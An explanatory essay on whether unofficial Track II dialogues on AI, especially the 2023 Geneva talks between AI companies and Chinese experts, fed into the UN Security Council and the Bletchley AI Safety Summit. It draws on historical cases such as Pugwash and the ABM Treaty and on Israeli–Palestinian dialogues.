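# Whether Track II diplomacy on AI can feed into official forums such as the UN Security Council and the UK AI Safety Summit

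## Unofficial dialogue, official forums and the routes between them

Track II diplomacy is private dialogue about policy between people who speak only for themselves and not for their governments, such as scientists, academics, company staff and former officials. They usually come from countries that distrust each other. William Davidson and Joseph Montville introduced the name in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 1981 to distinguish this kind of contact from the "track one" work of diplomats. The practice is older than the name, since scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain had been meeting at the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear arms since 1957.

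American and Chinese experts have met this way repeatedly to discuss AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls their meetings "essential forums" for candid technical talk while official channels are constrained. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that such talks had fed into the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI and the UK's AI Safety Summit. Judging such a claim requires knowing how an idea gets from a private meeting into an official one, and what would count as proof that it did.

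### Authority, candour and deniability

Track I is official diplomacy, in which governments negotiate through people they have authorised to speak for them. Paffenholz and Hashem's *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (2022) describes one example, the 2018 Stockholm Agreement, which Yemen's government and the Houthi movement reached in a UN-sponsored process. The agreement provided for a ceasefire around the port of al-Hodeidah and a redeployment of forces. Scholars could not have made it, because they did not command the troops. But official diplomats have to be cautious, because the other government can treat whatever they say in the room as a position.

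Track 1.5 dialogues bring some serving officials, attending in a personal capacity, together with outside experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which runs such dialogues, cites the China–U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which brought active officials and officers together with retired ones and think-tank experts from 2004 to 2019. According to *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), officials can set aside their talking points and hear how the other government sees a policy. These dialogues also keep a channel open if official talks collapse.

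Track II dialogues leave out serving officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security for seven years. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in it, said on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the appeal is that people can explore where two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability" over the outcome. But he said a Track II can never claim more access than official, or Track I, talks, and the most it can hope to contribute is better ideas.

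Montville, one of the founders of the concept, repeated in his 2006 essay *Track Two Diplomacy* his earlier warning that unofficial talks are "in no way a substitute" for official ones. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) even suggests that "diplomacy" was the wrong word for the name. Participants do not represent a state and should not try to. Some practitioners have also overstated their successes, which is one reason officials distrust them.

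The line between Track 1.5 and Track II is also hard to draw. Peter Jones concedes at the start of his handbook *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that Track II "defies easy definition". Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded several US–China dialogues, finds the term "track 1.5" of little use because so many nominally private participants brief their governments when they get home. The distinction is even less clear on the Chinese side, where, according to Founders Pledge, participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission.

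### The two forums

The UN Security Council has fifteen member states, five of which are permanent and hold a veto. The presidency rotates monthly, and the country that holds it has considerable influence over which new subjects come up. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, issue a statement, or hold a meeting whose only output is a transcript. Outsiders can speak only when invited as briefers.

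The British government convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, drew up the agenda and chose the guests, who included companies and civil society groups as well as states. The summit could not bind anyone, and its main product was the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared political intentions. It also began a series of summits that continued in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025.

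Summits and the Security Council call for different tactics from anyone with a proposal. A summit has one host, so a single receptive team of civil servants may be enough to get an idea onto the programme. At the Council, an idea needs a member state to sponsor it, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto.

### Six ways in

Scholars use "transfer" to mean the movement of ideas, texts or people from unofficial dialogue into official policy. Paffenholz and Hashem interviewed 31 people involved in peace efforts in Yemen and Syria, compared their answers with the academic literature, and identified 36 ways transfer might happen. They sort these by how much control the outsiders have, from handing over a document, through joint meetings, to taking part in the official talks or advising those who do. Six routes cover most of what people have tried on AI.

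The most common route is probably the private briefing. Participants go home and tell officials what they heard, in a memo, a meeting or a conversation with old colleagues. One former US official, who took part in a US–China dialogue on AI and biological risks, described it to the news site DefenseScoop as a debrief over a beer. Organisers expect this on both sides, and some expect the other side's intelligence service to write it up as well. Since this route depends on whom the participants know, Founders Pledge advises funders to ask organisers how they plan to reach officials before funding them.

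Officials can also attend Track II talks as observers or use them to test an idea. A former policymaker or an academic raises a proposal at the request of someone in government, the other side reacts, and diplomats then decide whether to raise it officially. USIP and Founders Pledge both call this a "trial balloon". If the other side rejects the proposal, no government loses face. The practice also complicates later claims that Track II influenced official talks, because a proposal that appears first in one and then in the other may look like the experts' idea when it came from a ministry.

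Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, make the case for a joint public statement by American and Chinese experts. They argue that each government may hold back on safety measures because it assumes the other will not reciprocate, and that a statement signed by scientists from both countries weakens that assumption. As a precedent, they cite the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where scientists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted recommendations from the meeting's summary statement. A statement has more chance of influencing a summit if it is published some weeks beforehand, while officials are still drafting. By the eve of the summit they have usually settled the text, and the signatories can hope for little beyond press coverage.

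Sometimes an official meeting invites a participant in an unofficial dialogue to speak. In the summer of 2026, Edelman and his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, presented the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue at a UN conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva. A speech puts an idea on record in the speaker's own words and before the right audience, but the audience doesn't have to respond.

Dialogues can influence official forums through people as well as papers, when participants later take official posts. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist, ran private workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians for two decades, and many participants later became official negotiators. Advisory posts are a weaker form of this. The UN envoy's office for Yemen, for example, formed a group of Yemeni women whom it consulted during negotiations. Founders Pledge argues that Western governments have a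 strong incentive to hire from AI dialogues because they are short of AI specialists, especially ones who also know China. Influence through people is slow, and it is very hard to see when it works because officials present the ideas as their own opinions.

An official body can also invite input directly. Its secretariat publishes a call for written contributions with a deadline, and anyone who qualifies can send in a paper. *Transfer 2.0*, an article by Esra Çuhadar and Thania Paffenholz, argues for studying such consultations with the same tools as workshops. A dialogue that uses this route gives up its privileged access and becomes one submitter among many. But the route leaves the best paper trail of the six, since anyone can compare the submission with the final text.

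### Why a government would listen

Founders Pledge sets out seven "theories of change" that overlap a good deal, each an account of how funding a dialogue could make the world safer.

The most familiar explanation of how Track II dialogue helps is that it gives rivals information about each other. Two rivals who cannot see each other's intentions prepare for the worst, and each then reads the other's preparations as a threat. Meetings between experts can reduce this uncertainty even if the experts are not wholly honest, because each side can learn from who attends, who defers to whom and which proposals draw a frown. In Bayesian terms, trust affects both a government's prior belief and how far new information moves it. The exchange can also leave a government more suspicious than before, which is useful if the other side really is dishonest.

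Another theory is that Track II dialogues help by doing work that officials have no time to do themselves. Political scientists describe some lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", in which the lobbyist does research for a legislator who already agrees rather than changing the legislator's mind. Founders Pledge applies the idea to foreign policy as a "diplomatic subsidy". Edelman similarly said, from experience, that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. The standard example comes from the nuclear test ban negotiations. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell earthquakes from secret explosions, and the Soviets objected. Pugwash scientists suggested using unmanned seismic detectors, or "black boxes", instead. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission and was not a Pugwash scientist, credited the idea with a breakthrough, although the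 negotiators never used the boxes.

Dialogues may also train experts whom governments later hire, and they can test ideas for official talks already under way. If a new president has no interest in talking to a rival, the unofficial group can continue, perhaps with the last administration's appointees among its members, so later diplomats need not start from nothing.

Founders Pledge describes a case in which unofficial dialogue was used in a crisis. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military feared an American attack in the South China Sea. Chinese officials passed this concern to American institutions through Track II and Track 1.5 contacts. It then reached the Pentagon, whose leaders telephoned their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. The account of the unofficial channel rests on one anonymous former policymaker, but that person worked in the department that received the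 message, which makes it better sourced than most such accounts.

Founders Pledge gives its highest rating to the seventh theory, that dialogues can raise the alarm about a danger busy officials have not yet noticed. A session costs between $100,000 and $300,000 and can reach senior people in two capitals at once, including one where foreign charities can hardly lobby at all. The argument is plausible, but getting a subject onto the agenda does not determine what governments then agree.

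Founders Pledge has a stake in the answer and says it has only partly validated its theories. It cites a statistical study of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt, who found that official efforts combined with unofficial ones did better than official efforts alone, by about 20 percentage points. Founders Pledge rightly calls this weak evidence. Organisers may pick easier disputes, and parties who already want a settlement may welcome more mediators.

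### Early advice to organisers

Guest and colleagues published their report on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. They wrote it for one kind of meeting, in which mainly technical people from American and Chinese institutions, none representing a government, discuss catastrophe from AI systems whose goals diverge from their makers'. They drew on the history of Pugwash and Asilomar, handbooks of Track II practice and their own experience, though they admitted that their experience of such dialogues was limited.

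Much of the advice is about keeping a meeting credible with governments. Organisers should take money only from non-partisan funders. Pugwash lost standing in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as friendly to communism. Organisers should also meet somewhere like Singapore or Switzerland, and consider inviting people from third countries to make the event look less like a bilateral contest. However, many leading AI experts outside the United States and China come from American allies and might tilt the discussion against China. Participants should have good connections to the institutions the organisers hope to influence, because Guest and colleagues expected most of the influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations, with the public readout as a supplement.

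The advice is to meet under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The advice is less firm on whether to hide the guest list. Anonymity protects people whose careers could suffer from meeting a rival's scientists, but a readout without names attracts little attention. Paul Berg, who organised the Asilomar conference, thought that admitting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate.

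They also list ways a dialogue can do harm. Participants may come away impressed by the power of AI and keener to build it. Officials may take them for freelance diplomats and stop listening to them. Technical participants may accidentally reveal how to make systems more capable. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the same institute, IAPS, addresses the last risk by listing subjects that are fairly safe to discuss. These include safety evaluations and "red lines", which are uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would prohibit outright.

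### Four degrees of influence

A claim that talks "influenced" a summit can mean anything from a handshake to a changed treaty. It helps to separate four degrees of influence, because each needs different evidence.

| Degree | What has happened | Evidence it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials hear the proposal | Attendance records, guest lists, dated memos | Officials who listen out of politeness |
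| Agenda | Officials take up the subject | Dates that put the proposal first, and a known route | Both groups reacting to the same event |
| Wording | Text from the proposal appears in the official text | Comparison of the two documents | Stock phrases, or an older source behind both |
| Decision | The outcome would otherwise have differed | Archives, or testimony from the officials who decided | A government that had already made up its mind |

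These do not strictly build on one another. The test ban did not include the black boxes, so comparing texts would not show their influence, yet Seaborg's testimony suggests that they affected the negotiation.

Comparing dates is a simple way to test whether a dialogue could have influenced an official forum. NTI says that its dialogue on nuclear security produced ideas "many of which were adopted" at the Nuclear Security Summits, which were held every two years from 2010 to 2016. But NTI also says that the dialogue began in 2014, so it could not have influenced the summits of 2010 and 2012. NTI does not name the ideas, so readers cannot check for them in the communiqués of the later summits.

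Decision is the hardest degree to establish because it involves a counterfactual. Henry Kissinger attended Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, and a Pugwash contact invited him to Prague, where he learned in 1967 that the Soviets feared a rapprochement between Washington and Beijing. He became national security adviser in 1969, and the United States went on to pursue that rapprochement. Founders Pledge declines to credit Pugwash with this policy, though it would have good reason to like the story. Kissinger knew his European history, and any adviser might have seen the same opening once Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting each other.

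### Why the proof is scarce

Most accounts of unofficial dialogues influencing official forums come from participants and organisers, who need funding and can raise it more easily if they report success. Founders Pledge says that self-promotion makes some of the famous successes difficult to evaluate. Even honest participants have trouble judging their influence, because they were not there when the officials decided. One interviewee told Paffenholz and Hashem that there was no way to measure it because "we are not sitting in the discussions with all the parties." Another said that an idea goes through so many versions that nobody can say at the end which meeting it came from.

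Even public acknowledgement may be weak evidence of influence. The UN envoy for Syria mentioned his Women's Advisory Board in every statement he made to the Security Council in 2021. Judged by access, the board did very well, and one organisation told Paffenholz and Hashem that it used such mentions to trace its own impact. But none of the detailed descriptions they collected of effective transfer in Syria and Yemen concerned an initiative that women led or took part in.

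Secrecy makes it harder to trace a dialogue's influence on official policy. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule partly because a good proposal can become controversial once people know where it came from. Officials have the same motive to present a borrowed idea as their own. A dialogue that follows this advice and succeeds will therefore tend to leave little evidence of its influence. Deniability persuades governments to tolerate the talks, but it also lets them deny years later that they learned anything there.

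It is equally hard to prove that a dialogue had no influence. If the official record never mentions it, the government could equally have ignored it or used its ideas without saying so. Organisers sometimes use this ambiguity to suggest that the real influence is hidden. That may be true, but the lack of a record is not evidence for it. If the documents contain nothing beyond a guest list, they show only that participants had access.

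## Earlier dialogues with a documented record: missile defence, water and Jerusalem

The best-known success that advocates claim for Track II diplomacy is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had been urging Soviet colleagues to support such a limit since 1964, and historians have had decades to look for a connection between their efforts and the treaty. Unofficial talks between Israelis and Palestinians are a useful comparison because researchers have studied ordinary projects as well as famous ones.

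### The physicists' case against missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein on the danger of nuclear war, and took their name from the Canadian village that hosted the first one. When they began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security policy, and few of them knew each other.

By the early 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles that could intercept other missiles. Some American scientists had concluded that such defences would make the nuclear rivalry worse. If one country builds a system that stops half of all incoming warheads, its rival can get the same number through by firing twice as many, and extra warheads were simpler and cheaper to build than interceptors. Both countries then end up with larger arsenals and are no safer.

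They also worried about what would happen in a crisis. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200. If one fires all its missiles first, 800 get through. If those destroy 800 of the other country's missiles on the ground, it can fire back only 200, and the attacker's defence can stop them all. Each government therefore has a reason to fire first if it thinks war is coming, even if neither wants one.

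Frank von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* describes how American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues in 1964 that a determined adversary could defeat an ABM system, that deploying one would speed up the arms race, and that the two governments should limit such systems by treaty. The Americans had already worked out this argument at home. The talks therefore spread an existing idea, whereas supporters of Track II often say that private talks help people think of new policies.

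The Soviet scientists took some persuading. Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so an argument about the dangers of striking first would have been unfamiliar. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two American scientists who knew him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between.

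Many of those meetings took place outside the main conferences. Pugwash contacts led to a smaller bilateral group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, where the Americans could raise the subject as often as they needed to. Soviet scientists could read about the same debate in American journals, but those articles discussed what was good for the United States. A colleague they had known for years could explain why a limit would be good for the Soviet Union, and they had more reason to believe him.

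### How the argument could have reached the Kremlin

Von Hippel names two senior Soviet scientists who later helped change their government's mind: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Academy of Sciences for applied physics and mathematics. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has studied most closely how such people might have done it. His book *Unarmed Forces* uses archives, memoirs and interviews to examine the influence of scientists and peace activists on Soviet policy from Khrushchev to Gorbachev.

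According to Evangelista, a small group made the Soviet decisions on missile defence. It included the Communist Party leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and the members of an arms control commission. Scientists who attended Pugwash had personal and professional connections to these people. Some of their superiors in the scientific establishment had even closer connections and the leadership's respect.

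The Soviet government could also have learned the argument by spying on its own delegates. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) treats the scientists' relationship with Cold War states as central to the history of Pugwash. Soviet officials controlled who could attend, hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and kept track of what the delegates said. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. Government officials sat in on the bilateral study group that December. Evangelista suggests that a KGB agent among the Soviet participants could also have reported directly to the leadership.

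The Soviet position did change in these years. When President Lyndon Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the Americans pressed for limits on missile defences. Kosygin rejected them because he thought that offensive missiles were the problem and that a country was entitled to defend itself. A year later the Soviet government agreed to talks on both offensive missiles and defences. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed these Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969, but once they began, Soviet negotiators supported extensive limits on defences. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

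The scientists changed their minds before the government did, which is consistent with their having influenced it. But there is very little evidence that Soviet scientists appealed directly to leaders on the subject. In March 1994, while writing the book, Evangelista said that the Soviet archives contained less than one might hope, according to notes of a conversation published by Russian Peace and Democracy. Because the Soviet system was so secretive, the lack of a written record does not show that nobody gave the advice.

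Evangelista therefore has to infer the last step. Pugwash was well known in Moscow and its Soviet members were prestigious. Soviet leaders began to use the American argument about strategic stability, in public and in private, while those scientists were promoting it. This is reasonable evidence that the leaders had heard the argument, but weaker evidence that they believed it, because a government that wants a deal may adopt the other side's vocabulary to show that it is ready to negotiate.

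Two Soviet documents seem to support the claim more directly. In September 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report to the Academy's leadership on fifteen years of Pugwash. He credited its proposals with contributing to the ABM Treaty, the SALT agreement, and the treaties on nuclear testing, non-proliferation, the seabed and biological weapons. But he was an organiser justifying the trips abroad to his superiors, so the length of the list does not make it more convincing.

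The other document is a letter that a group of Soviet scientists sent to the Federation of American Scientists in the 1980s. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, an article in Physics Today, reports that the letter credited American physicists with convincing senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile and would stimulate an arms race. It is unusual for people to say that the other side's argument persuaded them. But the Soviet scientists wrote after President Reagan had announced a new missile defence programme, and they wanted the Americans to speak up against it, so they had a reason to mention the Americans' earlier success.

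### Other reasons for the Soviet change

The simplest rival explanation is that the technology did not work. Soviet projects had failed, and an effective defence had been judged unfeasible in internal assessments. If the leaders accepted this, they gave up almost nothing by agreeing to a ban, and would have signed one whether or not they thought defences were destabilising. Evangelista thinks considerable misplaced optimism about the technology survived in Moscow. If he is right, the leaders needed a further reason to give up missile defence, and the scientists had supplied one. The surviving evidence does not settle the point, and the odds seem about even.

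Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted some kind of arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington. That helps explain why they negotiated, but it explains less well why they would give up a weapon they still believed in when they could have offered something else.

Supporters of the American ABM programme argued instead that the Soviets agreed to negotiate because the United States was about to build its own system. The Senate voted on 24 June 1968 to keep funding the programme, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to talk. The Soviet leadership had probably decided before the vote, since three days is a very short time to reverse a policy. But the United States had announced the programme the previous September, and the prospect of competing with a richer country may well have made a mutual limit more attractive to the Soviets.

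Official talks, rather than Pugwash, may have persuaded Soviet leaders, and this is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. American officials made the same strategic argument to the leaders at Glassboro and again during SALT, so they would have heard it without Pugwash. Some Soviet citizens also reached it independently. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was outside the Pugwash circle, urged the leadership in a July 1967 letter to take up the American offer. Evangelista replies that people who came to this view on their own tended to be unusually independent and critical of Soviet policy, so they would not have been the advisers Brezhnev listened to.

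The political scientist David Holloway describes a broader change in Soviet strategy during the 1960s, from planning to strike first to deterring an attack by being able to retaliate. The president of the Academy of Sciences, who would have discussed arms control with the Pugwash scientists, argued for deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces. But much of the pressure for this change came from the military, and crediting Pugwash with it would exaggerate the group's influence.

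Of the four degrees of influence, access is well supported, while influence on the decision is plausible but unproven. The strongest version of the claim is that respected scientists gave leaders one more reason to do something they already had several reasons to do. A review of *Unarmed Forces* in Physics Today calls Evangelista's wider argument powerful and notes that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. His publisher acknowledges that many observers still think the influence of such movements was negligible.

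### Unofficial talks between Israelis and Palestinians

In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) compiled a list of 79 Track II initiatives between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004. They separated projects that tried to produce ideas for an agreement from projects that tried to improve relationships. The first kind became less common when official talks failed. There were 28 between the Oslo accords and the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, and nine afterwards. The number of relationship projects stayed at 14.

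The Oslo accords began as unofficial meetings that Norway sponsored between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Officials then took over the talks, which produced the 1993 agreement. Their influence is easy to trace because they became the official negotiations. This is rare, and most organisers of unofficial talks have to get their ideas into a process that other people run.

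Esra Çuhadar's article *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (2009) compares how four Track II initiatives on water and Jerusalem tried to feed into official negotiations. Çuhadar found mostly similarities between the two subjects, even though water is the more technical one. On both, the organisers relied mainly on recruiting influential people and affected the process of negotiation more than its outcome.

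Unofficial talks affect the process when negotiators arrive knowing more, for instance about what the other side cannot accept or which technical solutions are available. The talks affect the outcome when something from them becomes part of what the governments agree. Çuhadar found only one occasion when they affected the outcome. The organisers had then done a good job of carrying out their strategy for reaching officials, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will for an agreement.

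She also found that asymmetry between the sides hindered the transfer of ideas to official negotiations. If one side's participants go on to join or advise its negotiating team and the other side's do not, the ideas reach only one side's negotiators. Jones explains that organisers of problem-solving workshops try to treat participants as equals, regardless of the asymmetries in the conflict. That probably improves the discussion, but the participants are no longer on an equal footing once the workshop ends.

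The official negotiations on water had this problem too. The 1995 interim agreement covered water in Article 40 of one of its annexes. According to KAS, a German political foundation, disputes over water threatened to bring down the agreement, which put the Palestinian delegation under heavy pressure. Palestinian representatives nevertheless had little part in the concluding round. Israel came with clear objectives and wanted to avoid setting precedents for a final settlement. A Palestinian expert with good ideas from a Track II workshop would have had trouble using them.

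The Mountain Aquifer supplies about a third of the water that Israel consumes and almost all the water that Palestinians in the West Bank receive. *Joint aquifer management*, a chapter on the institutional options, notes that experts had long suggested running it jointly because of its physical properties. The interim agreements instead set up a coordinated structure, in which the two sides consult but do not hand the aquifer to a single body. The negotiators therefore adopted, at most, a weaker version of this idea. The main obstacle seems to have been domestic, since small, well-organised groups of water users had a lot to lose. Pressure from senior politicians eventually forced the water negotiators to finish.

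Some of the most detailed unofficial work came four years after the interim agreement, too late to inform it. *Joint Management of Shared Aquifers* (Haddad, Feitelson and colleagues, 1999) set out how Israelis and Palestinians could move towards joint management in stages, with sections on protecting the water, handling crises and bringing in private suppliers. An Israeli research institute and a Palestinian consultancy published it together as the final report of the project's second phase. The next real chance to use it was in the talks on a final settlement, which broke down at Camp David in 2000.

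Unofficial groups had even fewer opportunities to influence official talks on Jerusalem. The Oslo accords deferred the city to the final settlement, so for most of the 1990s the governments held no negotiations on it to which such groups could contribute. Water experts had a text to influence by 1995, while experts on Jerusalem were preparing for talks that kept being delayed. This difference in the official timetable probably mattered more than any difference between the subjects.

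Carson (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*, came up against the same difficulty with a later project, the Jerusalem Old City Initiative. Its organisers deliberately chose participants with close ties to officials. But Israelis and Palestinians were not negotiating officially during the project, and Carson found it hard to say whether the ideas had transferred. A proposal in a drawer may be a failure, or it may be waiting for a government that wants it. The political scientist Mick Dumper, who took part in unofficial talks on Jerusalem and refugees, gave his own verdict in the title of a retrospective essay, *The Middle East Peace Process: How Did I Get It So Wrong?*

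Dalia Dassa Kaye's research helps explain why Track II dialogues affect the process much more often than the outcome. In *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2005), she asked how to assess what regional security dialogues achieve, and complained that most of the literature came from the narrow field of conflict resolution. Her later book for RAND, *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), looked at arms control dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. She found that they had taught participants to think about security in more cooperative terms, and expected any influence on official policy to come over time. A workshop can change how its twenty participants think within a few years, but to change a treaty they must also persuade people who were not there, at a time when those people are making a decision.

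### Access, an opening and trust

Access to decision-makers is the clearest common factor in the Cold War and Middle Eastern cases. Soviet Pugwash members knew decision-makers, and the organisers Çuhadar studied chose influential participants for the same reason. But most of the Israeli–Palestinian projects she studied had access and still did not affect the outcome, so access alone is not enough. It also has to exist on both sides, although the Soviet case needed it only in Moscow because the American government had already come round to the scientists' view.

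The successful dialogues, unlike the rest, seem to have coincided with an opening in official policy. Soviet leaders were looking for an agreement and had doubts about their own technology when the scientists' argument reached them. Lieberfeld (2002), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa*, identifies another favourable moment. Between 1985 and 1990, white South Africans held unofficial meetings with the banned African National Congress. Lieberfeld concludes that these meetings contributed to official decisions about whether to negotiate, both directly and through public opinion and party politics.

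That fits work by Ronald Fisher and Susan Allen Nan, cited by Çuhadar and Dayton, which suggests that Track II is most useful before official negotiations begin. A government that is still deciding whether the other side is worth talking to can learn a lot from an unofficial meeting. Once negotiators are bargaining over clauses, they have their own experts and instructions, so they have less use for outside advice.

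Trust among the participants appears to matter because persuasion is slow. The Americans needed more than one conference to persuade the head of the Soviet delegation, and he had to believe that they were not simply advancing American interests. Pugwash started in 1957, so by 1964 scientists on both sides had had seven years to get to know each other. It is less clear that trust between scientists made their governments trust each other. Neither government used Pugwash to exchange information about its ABM plans, and the scientists had no obvious role in assuring Moscow that Washington would keep its word.

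### The trouble with famous cases

People study Pugwash because it is famous, and it is famous partly because people believe it succeeded. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable. A researcher who looks only at dialogues that preceded a treaty may find that all of them had well-connected members, but cannot learn from this how many well-connected dialogues were not followed by a treaty. The Israeli–Palestinian record suggests that there are many such dialogues.

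The big successes are still worth studying. A few large wins may account for most of the benefits of attempts to influence policy. A funder would then want to know how large the best case was, even if the typical dialogue achieved little. Tracing who persuaded whom and when in a single case can also show how influence works, though not how often to expect it. Pugwash in particular may be a poor guide to other dialogues, since few of them have participants as close to power as the Soviet scientists were.

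Comparative studies reduce the problem but do not remove it. Fisher compared nine violent and long-running conflicts in which outsiders had held problem-solving workshops, and reported that the workshops often had a positive effect on the wider peace effort. But many scholars in this field also organise dialogues, and the participants who agree to talk to them may not be typical. In *Tracking for peace*, De Vries and Maoz described the obstacles that kept Israeli–Palestinian dialogues from having more political influence, but they drew only on the experience of Israeli-Jewish participants.

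Practitioners have turned lessons like these into advice. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for USIP, revised a model of which kind of dialogue suits which circumstances. Such advice is sensible, but there is little empirical evidence behind it. Çuhadar and Dayton found that the Israeli–Palestinian organisers shared a set of unvalidated beliefs about what helps ideas reach officials. The organisers also planned little for how to get their ideas across, so it is difficult to tell whether a project failed because the conditions were wrong or because nobody had arranged to deliver the results.

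A better test would start from a full list of dialogues and follow the forgotten ones as closely as the famous ones. Çuhadar and Dayton's list of 79 initiatives comes closest, though they had to ask leading figures in the field to check it and add any that were missing.

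## The Geneva talks of 2023 between AI companies and Chinese experts

Three North American AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times's claim about the Security Council and the Bletchley summit, published on 11 January 2024, concerned these talks. The only evidence available is press reports, dates and the names of a few people who spoke at the official meetings, whereas historians of Pugwash can draw on archives and memoirs.

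### What the participants disclosed

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened both meetings. *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024) reports that its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the Financial Times he had seen a chance to bring together important American and Chinese actors, and mainly wanted to underscore the risks and opportunities of AI models used worldwide. The companies sent scientists and policy experts. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions that the press accounts do not name.

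Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) lists the big Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu as absent, and adds that Google DeepMind received a briefing on the talks but did not attend. The talks therefore included American companies that build leading AI systems but not their main Chinese competitors.

The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion and investment in safety research. They also explored technical cooperation and policy proposals, with the long-term aim of finding a scientific way to develop more powerful AI safely. But none of the press accounts describes any of the proposals, so outsiders cannot check whether they appear in official texts.

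Accounts of what governments knew about the talks come from an unnamed negotiator who was present. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that White House, British and Chinese officials were briefed before the meetings. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* also reports that all three governments knew in advance. Firstpost makes the stronger claim that officials gave the talks "support", which advance knowledge alone does not establish. The Chinese embassy in London gave the Financial Times only a general statement that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance.

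### Several versions of one claim

Many readers saw the claim about the Council and the summit in outlets that summarised the Financial Times's reporting, including the technology news site DailyAI. These outlets paraphrased the claim in different ways instead of quoting it.

| Account | Link to the Council and the summit | What governments knew |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | The talks "had an impact on the discussions surrounding" both | The White House was aware of the planning |
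| Firstpost | The talks "contributed to discussions at" both | American, British and Chinese officials gave support |
| DailyAI | The talks covered proposals "potentially feeding into" both | No mention |
| Asia Business Daily | Participants exchanged views on proposals "discussed at" both | All three governments knew in advance |
| Il Sole 24 Ore | No mention | All three governments received briefings beforehand |

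DailyAI claims only that the Geneva talks may have fed into official discussions. "Discussions surrounding" a meeting could mean a conversation in a corridor or a comment on a draft, while "discussions at" a meeting suggests that ideas from Geneva came up in the official session.

Asia Business Daily reports that the proposals went the other way, from the Security Council and the summit to the Geneva talks. If that is correct, Geneva was one of many places where people discussed the proposals afterwards, and Track II spread official ideas rather than supplied them. The talks could still have been useful, because a company might learn how Chinese experts read a British idea. But similar wording in the Geneva proposals and the official texts would not be evidence that the talks had influenced either forum, since the official texts would have come first.

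Asia Business Daily's version cannot be right about the summit, at least as written, because people who met in October could not have discussed what delegates said in November. They could, however, have discussed ideas that British officials were already circulating. The newspaper probably garbled a sentence about proposals going to the two forums. The other three accounts that mention a link all describe ideas going from Geneva to the official meetings, but they relied on the same article and so count as one source.

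That article relied on people with knowledge of the talks, most of them unnamed. Shaikh gave his name, but the remarks Cohen relays concern what he hoped to achieve, not what the talks changed. Firstpost reports that the three companies and Tsinghua declined to comment. None of the accounts quotes a British official or Council diplomat who remembered hearing an idea from Geneva.

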